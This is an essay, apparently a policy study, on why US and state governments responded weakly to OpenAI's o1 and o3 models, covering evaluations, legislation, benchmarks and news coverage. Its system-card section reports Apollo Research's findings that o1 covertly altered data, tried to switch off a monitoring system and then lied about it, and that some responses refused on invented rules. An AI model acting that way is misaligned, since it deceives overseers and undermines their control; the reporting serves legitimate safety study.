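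House leaders of both parties set up an AI task force in February 2024, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Its co-chair Ted Lieu said in September that the report would be ready by the end of the year. It came out on 17 December, three days before OpenAI announced o3, and concluded the House's main effort to think about AI policy. The members favoured light regulation, sector by sector, as Elkind (2024) reported for Fox News in *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. Lieu called the report a first step and admitted that the pace of change had made the members aware of how much they did not know. Had the task force reported a month later, it would have had to address o3.

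The chip export rule was the only large measure that followed soon after o3. The Commerce Department published it on 15 January 2025, 26 days after OpenAI announced the model. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the rule changed the licensing of advanced chips and brought the parameters of some privately held models under export control for the first time. A licensing system for most of the world takes far longer than 26 days to write, so o3 cannot have prompted it. o1 had been out for four months and could have influenced a late draft. But the rule, like SB 1047, covered models based on the computing power used to train them, and was no better suited to models that improve by thinking for longer. The Trump administration withdrew it in May.

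### The institutes' test of o1

The American and British AI safety institutes responded directly to o1 by testing it. They shared their findings with OpenAI before the full release and published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, 13 days after the release. The tests covered cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. Specialists from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and two other federal bodies helped the American institute, so a fair number of people in government knew about o1.

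The institutes compared o1 with four earlier models: the o1 preview, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the main numerical results, with the best score among those four.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
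| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

In biology, the American institute found o1 roughly level with the best earlier models on multiple-choice research questions. The British institute did not publish its biology results. The one clear advance was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that none of the other models had managed. Overall, the institutes judged o1 largely on par with the earlier models.

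An official who read this in December 2024 would have had little reason to raise the alarm. Yet o1 had made large gains on exam-style benchmarks, and the difference has at least two likely causes. First, many of the institutes' tests had the model work as an agent, using software tools over many steps, and the version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes used workarounds but warned that a better-adjusted version might do better. Second, the earlier models used for comparison included the o1 preview, itself a reasoning model, so the comparison could not show how much reasoning had added since GPT-4o. The institutes called their findings preliminary and said they had limited time and resources.

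### o3 reaches officials

Three days after OpenAI announced o3, the law and national security outlet Lawfare published *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib, 2024). In it, the legal scholars argued that o3 "demands immediate regulatory action" and that Congress should stop treating AGI as speculation. Their main evidence was o3's score of 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. An earlier OpenAI model had scored 5%. They also noted that Altman had said days earlier that he would prefer a federal testing framework before releasing another reasoning model.

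Frazier and colleagues wanted rules in place before AI reached critical thresholds, coordination between countries, and preparation for the effects on jobs and the economy. Someone still had to turn these aims into a bill, whereas the 2023 pause letter had made one specific request. In Kingdon's terms, the Lawfare essay gave officials a problem without a proposal they could adopt. It also appeared two days before Christmas, when few officials were looking for proposals. The scholars acknowledged a gap in their case, which was that OpenAI had not finished its safety tests of o3, so nobody outside the company could say how much the model would help someone build a weapon.

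o3 received more official notice on 29 January 2025 in the International AI Safety Report, which governments had agreed at Bletchley Park to commission. The 96 experts who compiled it, chaired by Bengio, had finished writing in early December, but he added a note on o3 because its results suggested that progress might stay fast or even speed up. TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* also cited o3's results as a sign that more computing power would keep improving models. The experts summarised evidence for governments and left recommendations to others. Ministers therefore had the news about o3 before they met at the Paris AI summit in February. The summit's declaration was about inclusive AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

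Altman's briefing is harder to assess. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in January that he had scheduled a closed-door session with US government officials in Washington for the 30th. The column was mainly about expectations that a leading company would soon announce far more capable AI agents, so he may have planned to discuss those rather than o3. Axios published the column before the session, so it could not confirm what he said. Altman also seems to have proposed the session himself, which makes it weaker evidence of a policy reaction than a request from officials would be. By the 30th, DeepSeek R1 had been out for ten days, and officials may have wanted to ask about that.

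### Did the institutions of 2023 absorb the news?

On a charitable reading, governments did not need to do anything new about o1 and o3. In 2023 they had no one to examine new models, so they founded institutes to do it, and by late 2024 the institutes examined o1 as a matter of routine. This fits Downs's observation that institutions outlive the attention that created them. It also fits the veto message, in which Newsom cited the American institute's work on national security risks as an example of the evidence-based approach he wanted.

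This account partly fits the autumn of 2024. The institutes tested o1, found little to worry about, and told the company and the public. The lack of new measures would be far more puzzling if their results had been alarming.

But the American institute was poorly placed to absorb the problem, because it could do little more than examine models. Companies took part in its tests voluntarily. The October memorandum made it the government's main point of contact for frontier developers, but if it found that a model could seriously harm public safety, its job was to pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer. It could not delay a release. Congress never passed the House bill that would have given it a basis in law. Evaluators also had little time. According to Transformer, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had less than a week with the o1 models in September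 and thought its results probably understated what they could do.

Routine testing may help explain why o1 caused so little alarm in 2024, but it explains the response to o3 poorly. The 2023 order was revoked three months before the public could use o3. If existing institutions were the reason nobody proposed new federal rules, weakening their mandate should have made new rules look more necessary, but the federal government introduced no comparable safety measure during 2025.

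### What the AI Index counts

The volume of AI policy was higher after o1 than ever before. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI, tracks it in a yearly AI Index. The table combines figures from the index's 2024 and 2026 editions, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and that report's web summary, *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025). A dash marks a year for which these sources give no figure.

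| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 88 | 171 | 221 | – |
| Federal AI regulations | 16 | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| State AI laws passed | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide (2024 edition) | 1,247 | 2,175 | – | – |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide (2025 edition) | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |

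The figure of 16 regulations for 2022 follows from the growth rate of 56.3% that the 2024 edition gives for 2023.

The two rows for legislative mentions need care because Stanford HAI revised the series. The 2024 edition counted 2,175 mentions for 2023, but the 2025 edition counted only 1,557 for the same year. Within the 2025 edition, mentions rose by 21% from 2023 to 2024. Comparing the older figure for 2023 with the newer one for 2024 would instead show a 13% fall. Other series changed less. The number of federal bills proposed in 2023 went from 181 to 171 between editions, so the 88 for 2022 may be slightly too high to compare with the later years. The total of American federal AI laws since 2016 fell from 27 in the 2025 edition to 25 in the 2026 edition, which covers an extra year but uses a different method.

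These numbers suggest that politicians did not lose interest in AI after 2023. Congress heard from 102 witnesses in 2025, about a fifth fewer than in 2023 but more than five times as many as in 2022. State laws nearly tripled in 2024 and rose again in 2025. Politicians could still have become used to new models while remaining interested in AI as a whole.

Most of these measures have nothing to do with frontier AI. The 2026 edition counts any state law whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Examples for 2024 include an Alabama law against deceptive media before elections, a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems, and a Massachusetts law that puts $25 million of a $1.26 billion technology budget towards AI in state government. Some of the laws limit regulation, such as Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which restricts what the state may do about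 private use of computing power.

The 58 federal regulations of 2025 include the January order that replaced Biden's policy, the chip rule that the government withdrew four months after publishing it, and an order on AI education in schools. Repealing a safety requirement adds one to the count, just as creating one does. Congress passed only four of the 221 AI bills proposed in 2024.

The timing is also evidence against o1 as a cause. Most state legislatures finish their main work by early summer, so the increase from 49 to 131 laws largely came before o1's release in September 2024. Legislators were still responding to deepfakes, chatbots and automated hiring, which the public had encountered since 2022. Legislative activity on AI rose while action on the risks of frontier models stalled, because so much of that activity concerned other issues.

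### A fair deadline for o3

Comparing what governments had done by early 2025 with what they did in all of 2023 would allow less time for a response to the later models. The next table therefore covers the 334 days after each release, the time between ChatGPT's launch and Biden's executive order.

| Release | Day 334 | New steps on frontier AI in the United States by then |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 30 October 2023 | Voluntary commitments; Executive Order 14110 |
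| o1 preview, 12 September 2024 | 12 August 2025 | California's expert report; New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| o3 announcement, 20 December 2024 | 19 November 2025 | The same, plus California's SB 53 |

The EU's new rules for general-purpose models also took effect in this period, on 2 August 2025, but the EU had set that date in the AI Act before o1 existed.

The contrast with ChatGPT is smaller when the periods compared are equal in length, but it remains. The main steps in 2023 came from the White House and applied nationwide. The main steps after o1 and o3 came from two states, and the first took nine months to arrive. The state steps could still be delayed reactions if reasoning models prompted them or changed their contents.

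An official inquiry in California used a reasoning model as evidence for regulation. Newsom followed up his veto by asking a group of academics to study frontier AI policy. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, recommended more transparency about safety, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It said the evidence of serious risks had grown since the March draft, and cited OpenAI's safety report on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, in which the company said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

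State legislators had heard similar evidence more directly. *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio's presentation to a committee of the California Assembly, began after the title slide with benchmark trends from the International AI Safety Report. Bengio had added o3 to that report himself, so o3's results had probably reached the committee too. State legislators thus received a company's test scores through an international report that governments had commissioned in 2023. This gives some support to the view that those institutions still mattered, though more as a channel for evidence than as a substitute for new rules.

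The legislature then passed SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes as an attempt to turn the experts' recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto and 283 days after the o3 announcement. The law requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

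The law does not name o1 or o3. It still selects models by the computing power used to train them, but the total explicitly includes any reinforcement learning that a developer adds to an earlier model. This suits reasoning models, which developers make this way. It is only a hint that lawmakers had these models in mind, because developers had been using reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful since before ChatGPT.

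SB 53 would probably have existed in some form without o1 or o3. It grew out of the fight over SB 1047, which began in early 2024, and Newsom had promised to work on a replacement, 82 days before OpenAI announced o3. The two models seem to have made the experts' case stronger and more current. By mid-2025 they were only part of the evidence, since Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek also had reasoning models.

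The link is weaker in New York. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a month after the 334-day period for o3 ended. The act also requires the largest developers to have safety plans and report incidents, and these duties are the same whether or not a model reasons before it answers. Its sponsors were working on the same problem as California's, and the federal government had left that problem to the states, which would have been reason enough for a bill even without o1 or o3.

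The policy reaction to reasoning models therefore came late and at the state level, and the models were more supporting evidence for it than its original cause. It went further than the reaction to ChatGPT in one respect, because SB 53 is a statute and the federal government's 2023 actions on frontier models were not. A change of president alone cannot undo it, so its opponents need the state legislature, the courts or Congress. In December 2025 the White House ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

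## Test results and product access: what the public could see

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 in a half-hour video that was largely about test scores. Hardly anyone outside the company could try the model, so people had to judge it by benchmarks and rely on others who could explain them. When ChatGPT came out two years earlier, anyone curious about it could try it themselves.

### The gains on four benchmarks

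ARC-AGI, the test that Frazier and colleagues had cited in Lawfare, is made up of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but language models failed almost completely for years. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, reports that OpenAI's models took four years to get from 0% to GPT-4o's 5% in 2024. o3 solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles within the non-profit's usual cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. François Chollet, who created the test, called this a "genuine breakthrough" but did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

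FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 leading mathematicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, quotes OpenAI research executive Mark Chen as saying in the video that every model then on offer scored under 2%. Chen said o3 scored over 25% with a lot of computing power.

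SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems from open-source software projects. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reports in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that the best score rose within a year from 4.4% to about 72%, achieved by o3. Lovely attributes much of the recent progress on such tasks to better software around the models, so reasoning probably doesn't account for the whole rise.

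On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came with o1. GPT-4o answered 50.6% correctly and o1 answered 77.3%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). People with PhDs recruited by OpenAI for comparison scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted by HumanProgress. o3 scored 87.7%, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison copied into his *Live blog* (2024) during the announcement.

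These scores are now out of date. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later, redesigned test in the same series, when ARC Prize tested it in a favourable set-up (Fortune, 2026).

### Doubts about the scores

The FrontierMath result was the first to come into question. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned and owned its 300 core problems. OpenAI could also see the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep to itself. Its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI as the sponsor without permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before announcing o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying for them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded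 by OpenAI*, had made this complaint public.

OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, and there is no evidence that it broke the agreement. But a company that has the answers can use them to check its progress and choose between versions of a model, which could raise its score without training on the problems. Epoch AI later acknowledged in *What is Epoch* that OpenAI's position as the only AI company with access had "diminished confidence" in its models' results.

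ARC Prize puts the cost of o3's ARC-AGI test at about $26 a puzzle for the cheaper run and $4,560 for the more expensive one, based on the price OpenAI later charged for a stronger version of o3. A person would do the same puzzle for about $5. OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the test's public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize could not say how much that had helped. A combination of inexpensive programs from a public competition had also reached 81% on another private set of puzzles. Chollet nevertheless thought the advance was real and expected the cost to fall quickly.

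When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it scored lower on all four tests.

| Test | o3 as announced, December 2024 | o3 as released, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% |
| FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 72% | 69.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 83.3% |

The two ARC-AGI figures in each column are for different amounts of computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the released o3 was a different model from the one first tested. It used less computing power for each answer, OpenAI had adjusted it for use as a chatbot, and it had not been trained directly on the puzzles. At its highest setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize gave it no official score at that setting. It scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor.

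The figure of about 10% came from Epoch AI's FrontierMath test. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, argued that the gap between this figure and the higher one OpenAI published in December was a reason to examine AI benchmarks more closely. BusinessGhana says OpenAI had not necessarily lied, since its December results also included a lower figure. The released model's scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, as reported by Beebom, were only a few points below December's.

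The doubts apply mainly to the two most striking results, and even there a large gain remains. A score of 53% on ARC-AGI is still more than ten times GPT-4o's. In December 2024 an official could have known that the best result took an enormous amount of computing power, but not that the product would score lower four months later. The later findings may have made it easier to dismiss o3 in 2025, but they can't explain why officials paid it so little attention at first.

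### What one user could have noticed

In December 2022, someone who used a computer mainly to write letters, look up recipes and help a child with homework could try ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2022) had launched as a free "research preview". OpenAI warned that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, that rewording a question could change the answer, and that it was often too wordy. This person would probably have run into all of these problems within an hour. But few people had ever seen a program write a passable letter on request, and this ability was easy to see despite the mistakes.

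Free access to OpenAI's best model wasn't a given in 2023 either. In March of that year, OpenAI offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers, although Microsoft let people use a version free through Bing. Still, someone who didn't pay for GPT-4 had probably tried ChatGPT and could easily imagine a better version.

To use o1-preview, people needed a subscription and had to pick the model from a menu. OpenAI (2024) limited subscribers to 30 messages a week, then raised the limit to 50 five days later. The model was slower than GPT-4o and could not search the web or read uploaded files. OpenAI itself expected GPT-4o to be "more capable" for many common uses in the near term. In blind comparisons, the people who rated answers for OpenAI strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks that involved ordinary language.

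OpenAI hid the model's full intermediate steps from users, partly for competitive reasons and partly because it wanted to monitor those steps without training the model to make them presentable.

A more curious user could have learned more by testing o1 on trick questions. *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that o1 correctly answered that 9.9 is more than 9.11 and that 20 pairs of dice cannot add up to 250. It also reports that puzzles o1 couldn't solve were surprisingly hard to invent. These results are impressive only to someone who knows that earlier models got such questions wrong, because most people already expect a computer to be able to compare two decimals.

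OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, along with a $200-a-month subscription. *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* describes the plan as being for researchers, engineers and others who need the most capable models every day. The plan included "o1 pro mode", which used more computing power for each answer. Its main advantage was reliability, which OpenAI measured by asking each question four times and counting it as solved only if all four answers were right. Someone who asks a question once and gets a correct answer cannot see this kind of improvement.

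In December, the public could not use o3, though safety researchers could apply for early access until 10 January. Willison, who follows these models closely, wrote before the video began that he was a little disappointed that he probably wouldn't get a new model to try. Altman said o3 would come out shortly after the end of January, but OpenAI did not release it until 16 April, 117 days after the announcement. Only paying subscribers got o3 then, while free users could try a smaller model, o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025).

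The April version of o3 might finally have impressed an ordinary user, though perhaps for features other than its reasoning. It could search the web, run code and work from a photograph of a homework sheet. Outside experts found that it made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, but someone who rarely sets such tasks would hardly notice the improvement. On one of OpenAI's tests, it made up facts about people more often than o1 had.

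o1 and o3 therefore fell short of a product moment in different ways. People could buy access to o1 but had trouble seeing what was better about it, while o3's gains were on display for four months before anyone could buy it. If access alone had been the obstacle, the April release should have led to some reaction in Washington, and there is little sign that it did. This is a weak test, however. By April o3 was one of several reasoning models on the market, DeepSeek's free app among them, and OpenAI still asked people to pay for it.

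### What a legislator could make of the results

OpenAI's 2023 bar exam result for GPT-4 needed almost no explanation. The *GPT-4 Technical Report (2023)* put the model at about the 90th percentile on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which would-be lawyers take in many American states. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was at about the 10th. Many members of Congress are lawyers, including Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the Senate hearing that May. Semafor's *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* noted that ChatGPT had already made headlines with law school tests, the medical licensing exam and business school finals. Each of these exams is tied to an occupation, so readers could tell at once whose work might change.

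GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile was probably too high. *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) traces it to score tables from the February sitting of the Illinois exam. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than July candidates. GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 was at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and about the 62nd of first-time candidates. Among those who passed, it was slightly below the median overall and at about the 15th percentile on the essays.

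Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned the essay grading. The researchers who had first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected his lower estimate, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez still considered the result an impressive leap over GPT-3.5. But he also gave reasons to doubt that the exam is a good measure of the ability to do legal work, since it covers general law rather than the law of any state, and legal practice rarely involves answering multiple-choice questions.

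A figure can thus be easy to grasp and still mislead. The results for o3 had nearly the opposite problem, because their significance was hard to see. A score of 25% looks like a failing mark unless the reader knows that professional mathematicians wrote the questions to be extremely hard. The ARC-AGI puzzles are even more confusing, since they matter precisely because people find them easy. A legislator who heard that a computer could now do them might reasonably have wondered why that was news. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a conference in September 2024 that language models were approaching a technical depth that most non-experts could not evaluate, according to a *Newscard* piece on o1.

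Some of the results, though, were simple enough for any senator to repeat in a hearing. In September 2024, OpenAI said that o1 had beaten people with PhDs on science questions and had solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o. OpenAI added that the first result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, but GPT-4's bar exam result had needed caveats too. The difficulty of explaining test results may have limited the reaction to o3, but it explains less about the reaction to o1. Unlike the bar exam, the science test, GPQA Diamond, is not used by any profession to decide whom to admit, so o1's score threatened no particular group. It is unknown how much the bar exam result influenced anyone in Congress.

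### Invisible progress, or a reasonable shrug?

In an essay for TIME on 8 January 2025, Lovely made the best-known case that AI was still progressing but most people couldn't see it. Lovely argued that the gains were in areas they didn't deal with, such as graduate-level science and software engineering. Reports in late 2024 that the leading companies were getting less out of building ever larger models had encouraged a belief that AI had stalled since GPT-4. Much of the press had also paid o3 little attention.

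He thought the most important gains were in AI research, because automating it might speed up progress everywhere else. His best evidence was a study by METR, the testing organisation, which compared AI agents with human experts on new machine-learning tasks. The agents outperformed the experts when both had the equivalent of two hours. With more time the median expert did better, although the best agents still beat well over a third of the experts at eight hours.

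He then argued that if legislators judge AI by the chatbots they use, they will underestimate it, and the United States may not adopt binding safeguards until a "warning shot", an incident or demonstration alarming enough to force action. He feared that no such warning would come in time, or that people would ignore it.

Lovely's essay explains well why a member of the public might have been indifferent to o3. It explains governments' inaction less well, because it gives no evidence of what officials knew or why they did nothing. The American and British institutes had tested o1, so governments did not have to judge it by using it as a chatbot. The essay also originally cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers as evidence, but TIME later removed the reference because, according to its correction, MIT had retracted the paper.

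Lovely conceded to sceptics that the hidden gains of 2024 might not add up to as big a leap as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that ordinary users still met invented facts and basic failures of reasoning. A sceptic can go further and argue that the muted response was right, because governments regulate what products do to people. High benchmark scores do not harm anyone, and in December 2024 o3 had not harmed anyone either. The test questions also have known answers that a computer can check, unlike most work. On one of OpenAI's own tests of short factual questions, o1 gave false answers 44% of the time, which was better than GPT-4o's 61% but still a high rate for a model that outscores people with PhDs on other tests.

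This reply is a strong defence of officials who waited, but it doesn't fully explain the contrast with 2023. ChatGPT made the same kinds of mistakes, and OpenAI put false answers first in its list of the chatbot's limitations, yet the hearings and the executive order still went ahead. A sceptic could answer that governments overreacted in 2023 and had since learned better. That is possible, but it is a claim about how officials changed, which the models' test scores can't settle.

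Lovely and the sceptic disagree most about whether a government should act on a dangerous ability before anyone has used it to do harm. OpenAI's safety report on o1 is more relevant to that question than any of the benchmarks.

### Risk signals in the o1 system card

OpenAI rated its models for four kinds of catastrophic risk on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Its rules allowed it to release a model rated medium but not one rated high. o1-preview was its first model to get a medium rating for chemical and biological risk, and the full o1 got the same. In the system card, OpenAI based the rating on o1's ability to help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal and the model could not give other people the necessary laboratory skills. But it thought o1's ability to help experts might be an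 early sign of what later models could do.

Apollo Research, an outside group that studies whether AI systems deceive the people who run them, tested o1 in invented situations where its instructions conflicted with what its developers or users wanted. When told to pursue its goal at all costs, o1 secretly altered data to serve that goal in 19% of trials and tried to switch off what it took to be a monitoring system in 5%. GPT-4o did neither. When questioned afterwards, o1 nearly always denied what it had done or made up an explanation. Without the instruction to pursue its goal at all costs, o1 still altered data in 6% of trials.

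Apollo had designed these situations to bring out deception, so the rates are weak evidence of how often o1 would deceive in normal use. Apollo also thought such behaviour was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe because o1 did not seem capable enough of acting on its own, though Apollo had not tested this directly. OpenAI ran an automated monitor on about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, which flagged 0.17% as deceptive. Many of those were trivial, such as invented references or a refusal based on a rule that didn't exist.

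An official who read the whole card would have seen mixed results. o1 was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and made up fewer facts, and OpenAI rated it low for both cyberattacks and acting autonomously. A "medium" rating meant that the risk had gone up and that the model was one step below the level at which OpenAI would have had to withhold it, though a busy reader probably took it for a middling grade.

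The card still gave governments a better reason for concern than anything in the early versions of ChatGPT that most people had used. Biden's 2023 executive order had named help with biological weapons and evasion of human control through deception as dangers, and OpenAI was now publishing early, limited evidence of both. But a subscriber who asked o1 for a letter or a recipe would never have seen that evidence, and Biden had no demonstration like the Springsteen song to show him what had changed.

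## News, search and survey data: had audiences grown used to AI advances?

People could read about o3 even if they could not try it. If the reaction to o1 and o3 was quiet because audiences had grown used to AI advances, interest in AI should have weakened as announcements accumulated, regardless of what the new models could do. Researchers have measured attention to ChatGPT closely, but there is much less evidence on the later models, and some of it comes from studies with other purposes.

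### A slow start for ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles that mention AI, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The articles come from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites based in the United States, Britain and India. The paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise, but its detailed results show an increase from 132 articles a month to 842, which is slightly more than sixfold. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

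Coverage also presented AI as a danger more often after the launch. Two people independently read 400 sentences that touched on danger, half from before the launch and half from after it. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from mentions of specific misuses such as fraud, and much of the rest from vague remarks about AI's dangers. References to corporate and national leaders also became more common. Some of this coverage was probably about officials who were already reacting, since the period ends two weeks after Altman's Senate testimony.

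Attention to ChatGPT took a while to build. According to GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*, online coverage worldwide rose sharply from 4 December 2022, levelled off, and then climbed steadily from 4 January 2023. Searches followed almost the same pattern. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, which presents research by Columbia University's Tow Center, also dates the real growth in online coverage to January and February. By then BuzzFeed had said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine, and Google had announced a rival called Bard. Television channels began to run stories about chatbots nearly every day.

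ChatGPT held the world's attention for two months partly because other companies responded to it, and each response made news. Many people still knew little about it in April 2023, when about half of the voters in a Fox News poll said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT.

Interest showed signs of falling later that year. GDELT Project's *Generative AI Coverage Steady In Business Press But Fall In Search Interest* found that business channels mentioned generative AI at a stable rate after July, while general news channels hardly mentioned it and American searches for the term fell. The drop in searches is weak evidence of boredom, because most people who used a chatbot would never have searched for "generative AI".

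Press coverage of AI had also declined once before. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, counted articles about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. The number peaked in 2019, declined, and surged in 2023. They also read 208 articles from the year to June 2022 and found more disappointment with AI than extravagant hope. ChatGPT came out five months later. If readers had tired of AI by 2022, one product was enough to revive their interest, so habituation can't be permanent.

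### Looking for o1 and o3 in the coverage

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyses 20,581 news headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and finds that coverage rose in October 2024 and January 2025, then declined gradually in mid-2025. OpenAI released the o1 preview in September 2024, then released the full o1 and announced o3 in December, so neither rise came in a month when one of these models appeared.

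That doesn't quite rule them out. Coverage of ChatGPT grew most a month or two after its launch, and a similar delay would put o1's effect in October or November and o3's in January or February. The study's abstract links both peaks to "major AI developments" but names none of them, and many other events could have contributed. In October the Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry both went to work connected with AI. In January a new American president took office, and DeepSeek released R1. Bulldog Reporter, a trade publication for public relations, counted more than 63,000 media mentions of DeepSeek on 26 January alone, despite the news from the new administration. DeepSeek probably accounts for far more of the January peak than o3 does.

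The headlines were also more often positive (18.3%) than negative (5.1%), and most of the rest were neutral. Two of the five main themes were stocks and market growth. These figures aren't comparable with those of Ryazanov and colleagues, who studied whole sentences from other outlets. Still, someone who followed AI through headlines in late 2024 would have seen it covered mostly as a business story, which gives officials little reason to act.

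*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) is less helpful because its 22,230 articles from ten technology outlets stop in July 2024, two months before o1. None of these studies tracks searches for o1, o3 or DeepSeek. Interest in o1 and o3 would be hard to measure that way anyway, because people could use o1 through ChatGPT without searching for its name, and O3 is also the chemical formula for ozone.

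People who work in technology stayed interested in AI. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* reports on an analysis of 24,910 posts that reached the top ten on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, between January 2019 and August 2025. AI's presence there grew roughly tenfold and was highest in 2025. These readers had seen more AI announcements than almost anyone, so they should have been the first to get used to them. But they also had professional reasons to keep paying attention, which most voters and legislators lacked.

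### The "wall" stories of November 2024

Between o1's release and o3's announcement, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of one another that leading AI companies were getting disappointing results from their next large models. Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024) summarized the reports. Some OpenAI employees said that Orion, the company's next main model, would not improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google and Anthropic were also having delays and setbacks.

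The reports were about pre-training, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of unlabelled text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up this stage had plateaued. But most of *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) was about the technique behind o1, which offered a way past this plateau. A dozen scientists, researchers and investors told Hu and Tong that the technique could reshape competition in AI. Noam Brown, who had worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

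The companies' leaders, who had a commercial interest in the matter, disagreed with the gloomier reading. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes Altman's reply, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would bet on progress continuing but wasn't certain of it, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, NDTV's copy of the Bloomberg story.

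As reports of an AI slowdown spread, it was easy to miss the part about o1. An article published on 19 November had the headline *AI is hitting a wall* (2024), followed by the words "just as the hype around it reaches the stratosphere". A week later, in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks (2024) wrote on the website of Georgetown Law, in Washington, that the era of explosive AI growth might be ending. It is unknown how many legislators or their staff believed this, but those who did had a respectable source for it and one less reason to act quickly.

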